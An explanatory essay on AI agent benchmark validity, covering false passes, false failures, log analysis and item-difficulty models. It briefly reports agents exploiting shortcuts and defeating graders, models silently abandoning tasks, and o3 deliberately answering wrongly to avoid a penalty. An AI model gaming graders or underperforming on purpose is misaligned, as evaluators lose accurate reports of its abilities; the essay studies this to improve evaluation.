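At least two of the ten benchmarks have changed status since the audit. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a revised version in March 2026. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrected answers and stricter grading in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but gives no score for an agent that does nothing. An outside audit by Amazon prompted many of these changes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page describes a more drastic clean-up that kept only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of the discarded answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight it was forbidden to cancel.

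OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models' exposure to the solutions during training, and recommends that other developers stop too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark outside the ten, while it was still in development. For one type of attack, the grader checked for signs of an attempt but not whether the attack had worked, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. They found an unintended network route to the target, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

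### From an open shortcut to a misleading score

A benchmark can contain a shortcut that no agent takes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore ask whether a shortcut affected a particular score. They use "protocol" to mean a benchmark's whole procedure, including what the agent can see, what it can change and how the grader works. They consider a protocol valid if an agent still needs the intended capacity to succeed.

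In their account, a score becomes misleading when the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. Suppose someone left a file with every product's true location in the simulated stockroom. The score is still sound if the agent never opens the file, or if it reads the file but ships the same parcels it would have shipped anyway. But if the agent copies the locations and ships all twenty orders correctly, the grader credits it with noticing a change that it never had to notice.

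The middle step has an exception. If a grader gives full marks to an empty submission, the score is misleading even though the agent hasn't used anything. Shao and colleagues count such cases too, although they say elsewhere that a finding requires all three steps.

They measure the inflation with a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Measuring S_intended requires a fair comparison, such as a rerun with the shortcut removed or a corrected grader. Without one, the shortcut is recorded but G is not calculated.

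#### What 2,385 traces contained

Shao and colleagues applied this scheme to 2,385 traces, the retained records of agents' runs, from 15 benchmarks. A program first picked out possible evidence, such as an agent opening a private file. A language model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each piece of evidence showed an exposure, its use and credit for it. Finally, a program checked that the evidence cited by the model existed in the records. The results for eight of the benchmarks were:

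| Benchmark | Traces audited | Traces with a shortcut or invalid credit | Chosen because they looked suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | No |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Yes |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | No |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | No |
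| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 (0%) | No |

Across the whole collection, 431 traces (18%) were positive, but 331 of those came from Frontier Science, so the overall percentage mostly reflects which traces the team collected. For five benchmarks, including the three marked in the table, the team audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so their rates aren't reliable estimates of how common shortcuts are in each benchmark as a whole.

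Even the rate for Frontier Science needs careful interpretation. Two models made 960 attempts at its scientific research problems, and the audit covered the 494 that passed. In most of the cases the audit flagged, the agent found the paper the problem came from and copied its solution. This is a false pass if the benchmark is meant to measure independent derivation, but it might satisfy a user who wants an agent that can find answers in the literature.

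The auditing method also makes errors. In 53 human-labelled traces from Frontier Science, it missed nine of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine derivations. It may therefore undercount copying where copying is common. Even a modest rate of false alarms could account for much of the share of traces it flags when shortcuts are rare. However, it agreed with every human label in a sample of 21 traces from MLS-Bench, including cases where an agent had read a hidden file without using it.

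#### Why the gaps are not an average

Shao and colleagues report G, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, for five cases. The largest value, 1.00, comes from WildClawBench, whose grader gave full marks to an empty submission. Two more, 0.86 and 0.84, come from faults that EdgeBench's developers found while building it. In a test that Shao and colleagues constructed, an unintended pattern in how the task was generated raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G is 0.62. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, so G is 0.45.

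In each of these cases, someone had already found a fault and had a second score for comparison, so none is a random sample of runs. The range excludes runs without a shortcut, where the gap is zero.

Suppose an agent in the stockroom makes 100 runs, and its score is the share of orders shipped correctly. In ten runs it copies the locations from the stray file and scores 1.00. With the file removed, it never adapts to the new code and scores 0.50 on the same runs, so the gap G is 0.50. In the other 90 runs it ignores the file and averages 0.70. The reported average is (10 × 1.00 + 90 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.73. Without the file it would be (10 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.68. The shortcut inflated the benchmark score by 0.05, which is the share of runs affected (10%) times G.

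An estimate for a whole benchmark therefore needs both the share of affected runs and the average gap among them. The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmark scores runs. If the stockroom runs were scored only as pass or fail, with 18 correct shipments needed to pass, all ten would fail without the file and pass with it, so G would be 1.00 for the same behaviour.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

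Automatic tests may be right about everything they check, but people can still claim too much from a pass. The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, compares such tests with human review of an agent's code. METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the project's own tests, which the agent could not see, in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

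Reviewers at METR then read the agent's code from 15 of the runs and judged that the project could accept none of it without substantial further work. Only four of the 15 runs had passed the tests, so only those four could be false passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and in one the core function was wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring each of the four up to standard.

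Four runs can't establish a rate. Even if half of all passing code were ready to use, about one in 16 samples of four would contain no ready code. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), reviewers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the reviewers were four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 AI contributions, and the estimate already allows for inconsistency in their own decisions.

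METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of better work. Human contributors normally revise their code after feedback, but the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to do so. A wrong core function is evidence against both the claim that an agent can fix the bug it was given and the broader claim that it can finish a developer's task unaided. Missing documentation is evidence against only the broader claim.

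### Controls against false passes

Before testing any capable agent, developers can look for false passes by running simple programs that plainly lack the capacity. This takes little effort but is still unusual. Of the benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' audit, only GAIA, which tests general assistants, included results for such a baseline, a search engine.

In an **empty-submission test**, the tester submits nothing or runs an agent that stops immediately. This test would have exposed the problems in τ-bench and WildClawBench in minutes. If the empty submission fails every task, passing requires the agent to act, but the required actions may still have little to do with the construct.

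An agent can pass without having the capacity if it gives the same answer to every question or lists every possible answer. On τ-bench, an agent that printed the entire database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, slightly more than one that did nothing. A model that always answers "unsafe" poses the same problem for R-Judge, a benchmark of safety judgments.

Graders need this control too. Im compared graders with human labels on tau2-bench. A rule that called every episode compliant with company policy would have matched the labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four automatic graders did better. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, always answering "yes" would have matched 56.8% of the time. The benchmark's own grader reached 81.8%, but the basic model judge reached only 58.4%. That judge passed a run that people had failed in 39.9% of all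 episodes, compared with 7.0% for the benchmark's grader.

Statistics that correct for chance agreement would reveal a judge that always gives the same answer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found no such statistics in 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation, though the sample was chosen to illustrate common problems. A grader or agent that scores clearly higher than it could by always giving the same answer must be responding to something in the task, but that could be a superficial cue, such as how politely a conversation ends.

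**Random play** means that a program chooses its actions by chance, as in ARC Prize's screening of its games. If the program never passes, an agent's pass is unlikely to be luck, but the number of runs matters. After 100 random runs without a pass, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent with 50 independent tries would have a 78% chance of passing at least once. Even if random play always fails, an agent may still have passed by systematic search, as ARC-AGI-3 has shown.

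With **isolated graders**, the developer keeps the tests, answers and scoring program where the agent can't read or change them, and clears away anything left from earlier runs. This would have fixed the vulnerability in SWE-Lancer. It doesn't improve the tests, and the agent may still know the answers from elsewhere. In METR's study, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub in several runs, which METR excluded.

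SWE-bench Verified received full marks for isolation in Zhu and colleagues' audit, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 of its tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a new parameter with a particular name that the instruction did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally skilled agent without that memory would probably have failed. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some of them. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

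Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that designers can't anticipate every shortcut, so evaluators should also read the records of what agents did. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a shortcut exists. Showing that agents didn't use one is harder because the search must find nearly every case. Shao and colleagues' method missed nine of 38 known cases.

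The stockroom test could pass all four controls and still be passable without the capacity it is meant to measure. An agent that does nothing ships no parcels, and one that never adapts falls well short of the pass mark. An agent that picks between the two readings at random for each order would pass about once in 5,000 runs. The grader can run on a separate machine. But an agent could visit both possible shelves for every order, scan both items and ship the one with the right name. It would get a perfect score without noticing the change, and an evaluator could detect this only from the log, which would contain two scans for every order from the first one on.

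## When does a failure fail to show that the capacity is missing?

An agent's failure is good evidence that it lacks a capacity only if agents with the capacity would usually pass. In the stockroom, an agent could notice the swapped digits and still fail because the simulated scanner crashed or a time limit ended the run at the fifteenth order. The grader might also reject correct shipments because the agent wrote the product names in capitals. In each case the benchmark would record the same result as for an agent that missed the swap.

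Benchmark developers can easily overlook such faults because they want tasks that current models can't solve, and an impossible task looks ideal. Impossible tasks also make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. If 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are impossible, they account for a fifth of the failures of a model that passes 50 tasks and two thirds of the failures of a later model that passes 85. SWE-bench Verified had faults of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

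### The tasks that no agent passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, September 2026) audits the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs and includes rejected submissions as well as accepted tasks. On 125 of the tasks, no agent passed in an ordinary run.

The record also contains three kinds of control run. In 1,605 runs, testers executed the task author's reference solution. In 1,309 they submitted an empty solution, and in 4,668 they told an agent to pass by any available route. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined these with logs and review discussions, then put each of the 125 tasks through a series of checks, stopping at the first one that applied:

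1. If the reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference solution (14 tasks).
2. If infrastructure failures account for at least half of the failed ordinary runs, the task is infrastructure-limited (8 tasks).
3. If there is firm evidence that agents can pass by defeating the grader, the task is passable only through an exploit (4 tasks). A suspicious score doesn't count as firm evidence. The team had to recover something the agent had left in place, such as a file, that defeated the check.
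4. If testers ran the reference solution at least once and it passed every time, the task is a certified-unsolved candidate (78 tasks).
5. Otherwise, the task is undecided (21 tasks). None of these has a recorded pass by its reference solution.

For 47 of the 125 tasks (38%), the record is not enough to conclude that the score of zero reflects a limit on what agents can do. Some of the undecided tasks may still turn out to be sound.

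A leaderboard would show 0% for both the iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights tasks, but the score on pipeline-tied-weights contains no information about the agents. All 18 attempts at that task ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done anything substantial. Agents also failed all 33 attempts at iron-codex, but the reference solution passed, and infrastructure caused fewer than half of the failures. The median failed run on iron-codex produced 275,373 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), so the agents had evidently done a lot of work.

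For 53 of the 78 certified tasks, testers ran the reference solution only once. This is weak evidence, because a single pass could be luck if the environment or grader behaves differently from run to run. Requiring at least two reference runs leaves 25 tasks. Even for these, the runs show only that one author's solution passes repeatedly, and a second solution written independently would be better evidence.

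The labels look fairly stable. A small change to the 50% threshold for infrastructure failures changed the labels of only one to three tasks. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed runs, though its majority agreed with human labels on only 41. So the rough proportions are more reliable than the label on any one task.

The most important limit, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress themselves, is that certification does not show that agents failed at the intended hard part. An agent may spend its whole run installing software and never reach the problem the author had in mind. The team treats where an agent failed as a separate question, and leaves it unresolved when the logs don't show where the agent got stuck. If the stockroom task had a certified zero, its reference solution would work, but the agents might have failed because they couldn't operate the scanner.

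The rejected submissions suggest how easily a flawed task can be mistaken for a hard one. Reviewers rejected 555 proposed additions or changes. Agents passed those rejected as ambiguous 17% of the time on average, and those rejected as broken or unpredictable 18% of the time. Anyone selecting tasks by low pass rate alone would have accepted many of them.

### Correct work that graders reject

None of the five checks tests whether the grader accepts correct solutions that differ from the task author's. This omission can matter a lot. In the repair of an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarks as Software*) found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. Some tasks had more than one fault. In 16, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Twelve had broken after release because something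 outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Eight had environment problems, such as too little memory.

Agents had never passed three of the 28 tasks. After the repairs, they passed these three 6.7%, 23.3% and 53.3% of the time. The repair of the last one, sam-cell-seg, changed the instruction and the tests but not the reference solution. The unrepaired version would therefore probably have qualified as certified-unsolved in the later audit, even though the fault was in the task.

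Repairing the faulty tasks changed individual agents' overall scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). In this case, the faulty tasks distorted claims about which agent is better less than claims about how much agents can do.

When an instruction and a test disagree, developers can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test so that it accepted any correct solution. In an earlier repair, the Chinese AI company Z.ai instead added the test's requirements to the instruction, which can give the agent part of the solution. But sometimes the instruction does need to change, as in one task where the grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte and the instruction didn't say so.

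Benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software have similar faults. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five such benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The final labels were:

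| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In WebArena, for example, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the book recommendations it had to find. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a test to block bots.

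If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and these error rates apply to its 40 failures, about four of the failures would be correct work and about two would come from broken tasks. Counting the four as passes and removing the two gives 64 out of 98, or 65%. This assumes all 60 passes are deserved, which Dong and colleagues could not check because they sampled only failures. Their overall estimate is also imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0%), and the samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks.

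Another 122 failures were genuine. In 36 of these, the agent failed mainly because it kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Only 17 failures came from errors in carrying out a plausible plan, such as clicking the wrong control. So even a correctly scored failure on these benchmarks is weak evidence that an agent can't find the right control. More often, the agent had failed to plan well or to check whether its actions had worked.

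### Reading the logs of failed runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading logs to find shortcuts, and they also use logs to find undeserved failures. They collect several causes that a score alone would not reveal. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, improved an agent's cybersecurity score by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were refusing some cybersecurity tasks, or stopping work on them without saying so, and that the benchmark counted both as failures. In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly because a high score would be penalised. A refusal or a deliberate mistake is evidence of how a model behaves, but only weak evidence of whether it has the capacity.

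Their method has four steps. Evaluators first decide which claim the logs should test, such as whether failures reflect a lack of ability. They then check that the logs contain everything needed to judge that claim, including the full instructions. Next, they write a rubric for labelling runs and compare the rubric's labels with human ones, preferably on runs they did not use to write it. Finally, they compare how often the labelled behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. For instance, missing packages would not explain low scores well if they were just as common in successful runs.

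Kirgis and colleagues applied this to the airline tasks in τ-bench, many of which an agent could pass by doing nothing. They found that the benchmark also failed agents unfairly. They looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively badly, since a faulty answer key can penalise the better agents. Two language models compared the failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and people then checked each task. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

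Without those tasks, the 13 models' average pass^5 (the probability of succeeding on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' reliability by nearly half.

That figure needs some caution because it compares scores on 50 tasks with scores on 25 of them, rather than scores on the same tasks before and after repair. Also, only failed runs were searched for faults, and removing tasks with many failures raises the average score whether or not the tasks are faulty. The documented errors are good reasons to exclude the 25 tasks, but the remaining tasks may also be easier.

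Outside evidence broadly supports the choice of the 25 tasks. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of these 25. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25, but also 12 tasks that people judged sound. A language model can therefore narrow the search, but a person still has to check the tasks it flags.

### Where the difficulty should come from

Developers can prevent many of these failures when they write the tasks. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), who also co-wrote the Terminal-Bench 3 audit, draws on his experience writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. His main principle is that difficulty should come from the problem, such as having to work out an approach and find out why something doesn't work, and not from the environment. An agent should not fail because it exceeded an unstated memory limit or because the task repeats the same easy step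 hundreds of times.

He calls one common fault "clerical difficulty." An agent may process a set of invoices correctly but fail because it put a dollar sign in a field where the grader expected a plain number. Formatting matters in real work too, but a benchmark of system administration shouldn't mainly measure it.

Another fault is a reference solution that relies on hidden knowledge. Suppose someone writing an invoice task adds spelling mistakes to the data and writes a solution that corrects exactly those mistakes. The solution passes, but an agent could clean the data sensibly and still miss one of them. Bercovich therefore checks whether a reference solution investigates the problem before fixing it. If it goes straight to the fix, the task writer may be using information that the agent can't get. The Terminal-Bench 3 screen also has a serious gap here, because a reference solution with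 inside knowledge can pass every time.

He also advises authors to run an agent five times and look for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 opened files in nano, a text editor designed for people at a keyboard, and then couldn't exit. That is a real weakness in the agent, but probably not the one the task's author wanted to measure.

The principle is harder to apply when the environment is part of the job. In Bercovich's own favourite task, the agent must install Windows XP inside a simulated computer without anyone clicking through the menus. If it leaves out one setting, a dialog box appears and the installation stops. Much of that difficulty comes from the environment, but people who administer computers deal with such problems routinely. A better rule might be that difficulty should come from the construct, which for some benchmarks includes handling awkward environments.

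An agent may also fail because it runs out of time. On the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs had timed out. When they gave agents up to 32 times as long, most of the timeouts disappeared and the agents solved more tasks, though not all of them. A failure at the original limit is often evidence that an agent is slow, which matters only if the benchmark is supposed to measure speed.

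Removing unfair difficulty can also make a task too easy. Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, describes a photosynthesis task in which the agent had to model a leaf. Plant scientists use several defensible models, but the grader accepted results from only one. Listing all the equations and constants would have turned the task into routine programming, so Wu named the family of models in the instruction and let the agent find the rest in the scientific literature. Wu wanted a task that an expert has to work at but can pass by reasoning correctly.

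### Does a fair task need a human solution?

The most direct way to show that a task is fair is to have a person solve it with the same information and tools as the agent. ARC Prize did something close to this when it kept only games that at least two people had completed. But this check may take a person months for the tasks that developers now want to give agents.

ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, started a dispute about this. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database. An agent solves a task only if it passes all the hidden tests, typically several hundred per task. At launch, none of the nine models tested solved any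 task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

Nobody had asked people to attempt the tasks, but Yang and colleagues guess that an average one might take a person or team days, weeks or even months. They argue that the tasks are "solvable by construction". Every test checks something the original program visibly does, and the agent can run that program with any input. Any general-purpose programming language can reproduce the behaviour. The original program also passes all the scored tests, since the benchmark's developers discarded those it failed. Yang and colleagues also say they reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command.

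A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, gives an apparent counterexample. The hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, use two commands, hrum and kfreq, that the documentation available to the agent doesn't mention. An agent could discover them only by guessing their names. If the post is right, the developers' review missed at least one such case.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument from construction. That argument proves that a passing program exists, but a test is fair only if a capable participant could also reasonably find out what to write. Yang and colleagues accept this in principle, which is why they searched for undocumented behaviour. They count obscure combinations of documented options as a legitimate part of the challenge.

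Because an agent has to pass every test, even rare problems matter. Suppose a task has 770 tests, the median number, and an agent has a 99.9% chance of passing each one independently. Its chance of passing them all is 0.999^770, or about 46%. At 99% per test, the chance falls to about 0.04%. Real tests aren't independent, but the calculation shows why an agent that has rebuilt nearly all of a program can get the same score of zero as one that has barely started.

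Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a ProgramBench task about a week after the launch. The task was cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. A model's solution can show that a task is possible without a person having to solve it. But a pass shows that the task is fair only if the grader would have rejected bad work, and *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) points out that the tests for cmatrix barely check the animation. The pass also doesn't show whether the other 199 tasks are fair.

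John Yang, who led the work on ProgramBench and earlier created SWE-bench, recalls in the same interview with Snorkel AI that people called SWE-bench impossible too. Models later solved most of its verified tasks, which is a good reason not to infer impossibility from early scores of zero. But some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible, and OpenAI helped make the Verified version for that reason. The precedent therefore doesn't resolve the objection about seqtk.

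A human solution is strong evidence that a task is fair, but it is not required as long as someone or something without inside knowledge reaches a correct result under the agent's conditions. For tasks that would take a person months, developers could test whether people can succeed with help from the latest AI models. Success would show that the task is possible with that help, but not that an agent could do it alone. Developers could also ask people to solve a few small tasks of the same type, which would test the instructions and grading method but not every large task.

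When a complete solution is impractical, developers can check whether the agent has access to everything the tests require. Automated audits make this feasible on a large scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Issues were more common where environments and grading were complex.

Such audits miss some faults, however. Buchanan and colleagues tried their audit method on 34 tasks from another collection, all of which people also reviewed by hand. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the method flagged, but they also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

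## How can one test that the intended element is what makes the task hard?

Checks like those on Terminal-Bench 3 can show that a task is solvable, but they can't show that agents failed at the part its author meant to be hard. A low pass rate on the stockroom task is evidence about whether agents notice changed rules, but only if the unannounced change lowers the rate.

Researchers have two main ways to check. They can compare many tasks and estimate how much difficulty each element adds, or they can change one element of a single task and compare the scores.

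### What a test taps and what its scores correlate with

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson divided construct validity into two parts. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve a test's items. Nomothetic span concerns how the test's scores correlate with other measures of differences between people.

A test can have the expected correlations and still measure the wrong thing, for instance if the models that are good at noticing changed rules are also good at operating the scanner.

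*Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (Embretson, 1996) compares two tests of spatial ability in which people see a flat pattern and pick the solid object it folds into. In the older test, they can reject many wrong answers by comparing surface features, which lets them reason in words instead of folding the pattern in their heads. Embretson wrote the newer test's wrong answers to block this shortcut. She analysed the results of 187 students who took both tests, about half starting with each. In her statistical model, the skill of putting symbols into words had a weight of 0.52 in the older test and 0.33 in the newer one.

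That suggests the redesign worked, but the raw data are less clear. Scores on her only test of this verbal skill correlated 0.41 with the older spatial test and 0.44 with the newer one, so the apparent improvement depends on how the model adjusts for other abilities.

### Estimating what each element adds

The linear logistic test model is a way to put numbers on what a test taps. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer developed it in the 1970s from the idea that an item's difficulty depends on the difficulty of the mental operations it requires. It extends the Rasch model, in which every item has a single difficulty and the chance of success depends on the participant's ability minus that difficulty. Fischer's model breaks the difficulty into parts:

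P(pass) = logistic(θ − Σ q_k η_k)

- P(pass) is the probability that a particular participant passes a particular task.
- The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, about 88% when x is 2 and about 12% when x is −2.
- θ (theta) is the participant's ability.
- k stands for one element of the task, such as an unannounced change, and Σ means adding up over all the elements on the researcher's list.
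- q_k is how much of element k the task contains, often just 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't.
- η_k (eta) is the difficulty that each unit of element k adds.

Researchers choose the q values in advance from their theory of the task, and the full table of these values is called the Q-matrix. The researchers then estimate θ and η from the results. The theory is supported if the listed elements predict which tasks participants find hard. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* describes the same approach for puzzles, in which researchers build the items from a theory and then check whether the theory reproduces the pass rates.

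The same η can lower different agents' pass rates by very different numbers of percentage points. If noticing a change has an η of 2, an agent that would otherwise pass 80% of the time falls to 35%, but one that would otherwise pass 98% of the time falls only to 87%. A difficulty that lowers a strong model's score only slightly may therefore still be large.

*Mental Rotation Performance* explains that η is a regression coefficient. A large value shows that tasks with the element are harder than tasks without it, after adjusting for the other elements on the list, but it doesn't show that the element causes the difficulty. Suppose every stockroom task with a changed code also has twice as many orders as the others. If task length isn't in the Q-matrix, the η for the changed code will include the difficulty of the extra orders. If length is in the Q-matrix, the model can't separate the two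 effects, because the changed code and the extra orders always occur together.

It is also hard to tell whether the whole list of elements is good enough. The usual check compares the model based on those elements with a Rasch model, which gives each item its own difficulty. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, note that this comparison almost always rejects the element-based model. Researchers can instead correlate the difficulties from the two models, but there is no agreed minimum for the correlation, so Baghaei and Hohensinn propose using simulations to set one. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* adds an error term to the model, so that the listed elements need not explain all of an item's difficulty.

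The assumption that η is the same for every participant is especially doubtful for AI agents. Models differ in what they find hard, so an average η may not describe any of them.

### Changing one element of the stockroom

An experiment avoids much of this trouble because the researcher decides which element changes. For the stockroom, the most useful comparison has three versions. In the first, the label code never changes. In the second, it changes after the tenth order and a message tells the agent what the new code is. The third is the original test, with an unannounced change. The pass rates here are invented:

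| Version | Agent must use a new code | Agent must notice the change | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | No | 85% |
| Announced change | Yes | No | 80% |
| Unannounced change | Yes | Yes | 35% |

The unannounced change lowers the score by 50 points. Using a new code explains only 5 of them, the difference between 85% and 80%. The other 45 are lost when the agent has to discover the change for itself, so noticing accounts for 90% of the loss. In the linear logistic test model, the same figures give an η of about 0.35 for using the new code and 2.0 for noticing the change.

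Now suppose the announced version scores 40% instead of 80%, while the original test, with the same tasks and grader, still has a pass rate of 35%. Agents do almost as badly when someone tells them the new code, so noticing accounts for only 5 of the 50 points. Most of the difficulty would lie in using the new code, perhaps because agents slip back into the one they used for the first ten orders. A low score would then be weak evidence of whether an agent notices changes.

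The no-change version is therefore not enough as a control. It shows that the changed code makes the task harder, but that is true under either explanation, and only the announced version can distinguish between them.

The researcher also needs enough runs. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point effect is about 33 to 57 points. With 20 runs of each, it is about 18 to 72.

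Even a precise result explains the failures better than the passes, because some agents may have passed by scanning both possible shelves for every order.

### Environments built before and after the task

Designers of workplace benchmarks often write a task and then collect the files it requires. An employee with the same task has to find those files among everything else on the company's drives. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much easier a task becomes when the designer has already collected the files.

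Researchers rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one had donated, with the identifying details rewritten. Two industry experts turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, and each expert selected files for every task. They typically chose nine files, while employees in some roles could see 775. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did every task both with the experts' selections and with everything the employee could see. Each task, its grading and the computing budget stayed the same in both conditions across the 192 runs.

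The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. The difference of 8.7 points has a wide 95% interval, from 1.0 to 15.6. Agents with the selected files read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria, compared with 72.8% for agents with all the files. When agents found the evidence, they did about equally well, meeting 82.7% of the criteria with the selected files and 84.2% with all the files.

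Hua and Lian also estimated that agents with all the files would meet 78.4% of the criteria, enough to close the whole gap, if they found the evidence as often as agents with fewer files did. This estimate assumes that evidence is equally useful however an agent found it. But the evidence that agents find among hundreds of files may belong to the easier criteria. If so, the extra files could also be harming performance in some other way that the comparison doesn't detect.

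If the construct is the ability to do office work, it includes finding the right documents, which the experts' selections mostly leave out. Leaving it out also affects comparisons between models. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when agents had to search and by only 7.7 when they didn't.

One of the eight tasks showed the opposite effect. Agents that had to defend a validation study, a check that a process works as intended, scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the listed evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help explain the evidence. Removing the search from that task may therefore also have deprived the agents of some information.

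Switching from one expert's files to the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. Some of this change must be due to chance, because the pass rate changed by at least 1.2 points on every task, including the three for which the experts had chosen identical files.

### Intended and realised difficulty

A task may not turn out to be hard in the way its designer intended. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore records both the intended difficulty and the difficulty of the finished page. Its 2,910 short tasks each focus on one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter only the one for invoices.

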